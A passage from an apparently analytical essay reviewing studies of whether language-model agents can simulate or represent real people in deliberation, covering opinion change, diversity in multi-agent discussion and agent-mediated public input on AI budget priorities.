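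This supports the fourth view's case for recording reasons. If the woman had once written "because it's fairer", the model would not have needed to guess. A system could also offer her one pair in which the fair proposal was the long one, which would distinguish the two explanations better than 40 more choices like the earlier ones. But the models in the study, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are now old, and a current one might do better. The perfect match between value and feature is also a worst case, because in a real record the two would not always occur together.

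### Whether simulated people change their minds as real ones do

A representative that joins a discussion also has to respond to it. If the woman would have dropped her objection after hearing good evidence about emigration, an agent that keeps repeating the objection no longer speaks for her, and neither does one that gives in more easily than she would.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared simulated changes of mind with real ones from America in One Room, the deliberative poll held in Dallas in 2019. They gave a language model 13 facts about each participant, such as party, age and income, and had it answer the survey before and after reading balanced briefing material. Five of the questions were about people in the opposing party, for example whether they were "not thinking clearly". The table shows the average change in hostility on a scale from 0 to 10.

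| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Real participants became a little less hostile toward the other party. Three of the models also simulated a drop in hostility, but one five to seven times as large. The hostility of DeepSeek's simulated people hardly changed, and that of GPT-5.1's increased. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where its simulated people moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. A council that used GPT-5.1 to plan a consultation might conclude that bringing people together would make them more hostile.

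Wali and Tayyab think the models were following a stereotype of partisans rather than reasoning from the briefing. In one test of this, they replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. This shows, as they say, that political content caused GPT-5.1's increase. But the unrelated articles also reduced hostility in simulated partisans more than three times as much as a weekend of deliberation did in real ones. More than half of Gemini's change after the briefing might therefore have had nothing to do with the briefing's arguments.

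The human participants spent days in moderated discussions and questioned experts, while the models only read. When the researchers added comments from other simulated participants, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on only one of the five questions, but Gemini's change grew to 18 times the human change. The simulated people were also based only on demographics, and in the study by Park and colleagues, simulations of that kind predicted people's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. A simulation based on an interview might change its answers more realistically, but Wali and Tayyab didn't test any.

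Flechtner examined what happens when the models talk to one another. He ran 1,980 simulations with groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the simulations had no discussion, for comparison. Each agent rated the considerations and ranked the policies at the start and end of each simulation, as assembly members had done. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of discussion quality, which includes respect and justification, compared with 2.98 for participants in a real deliberative poll.

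The agents' opinions were initially about a third as diverse as those in the human assemblies. Flechtner measured a group's diversity by the average distance between its members' answers, which began at 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. Discussion brought people closer together, to 17.6, but moved the agents slightly further apart, to between 6.8 and 6.9. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' starting figure only to about 9.5.

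The low starting diversity is not surprising, since these agents had identical instructions and didn't represent anyone. In a smaller test of 60 discussions, Flechtner therefore gave the agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. Their diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the discussions still didn't change them as they changed people. In the human assemblies, members came to agree more about the considerations and even more about the policies. The agents' agreement about the considerations rose by about as much as the people's had, but their agreement about the policies stayed the same. Their score on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's preferences fit its reasons, did not improve either.

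Flechtner concludes that the agents adjust their considerations to suit their preferences. The test was too small to establish this and covered only three topics and two models, but it suggests that giving each agent a distinct starting point is not enough to make its later changes realistic. Readers of the transcripts could easily miss the problem because the agents are polite and give reasons for what they propose.

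### Agents that give public input on AI policy

Anthis and colleagues tested agents that represent real people in discussions of AI policy. Public input is hard to get because the subject is technical and some of the relevant information is private, so the researchers hope that agents could join discussions that most people can't. In their first experiment, agents for simulated people held 1,000 discussions to draft rules for large groups of AI agents. The rules included some interesting ideas, such as protections for agents that report others. But the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as early as it could. Like Habermolt's general statements, the rules may have been acceptable to everyone because they didn't require anyone to give anything up. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget between four priorities, where more money for one means less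 for another.

In the main experiment, 746 participants compared three ways of dividing such a budget. The study reports that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between a single AI system and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the difference in perceived fairness. However, the share recovered depends on which of the participants' answers are used. The 68% matches a questionnaire they completed after each process, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single system and speaking for oneself scored 0.38 above it. When participants compared all three directly, agents recovered about 58% of the difference (0.33 of 0.57). On ratings given during the process, they recovered about 40% (0.08 of 0.20).

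Participants' own budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer twice, since no group filled in the budget again without any process in between. But if people really change their minds this much, an agent that keeps defending the budget from the interview will often be defending one its user has abandoned. People represented by an agent also seem to do less of the rethinking that deliberation is supposed to encourage, though the difference of 1.5 points is small.

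None of this shows that an agent can answer for someone on a new question, because each agent had just interviewed its user about the topic it went on to discuss. The same data might help test whether one can, since every participant went through all three processes, each on a topic drawn at random from six, and stated a preferred budget before each one. Researchers could give a model the interview about one topic, such as privacy, and have it predict the same person's budget for another. If its predictions were no closer to that person's budget than the average of all the other participants' budgets, the model would have learned little from the interview beyond the person's views on privacy.
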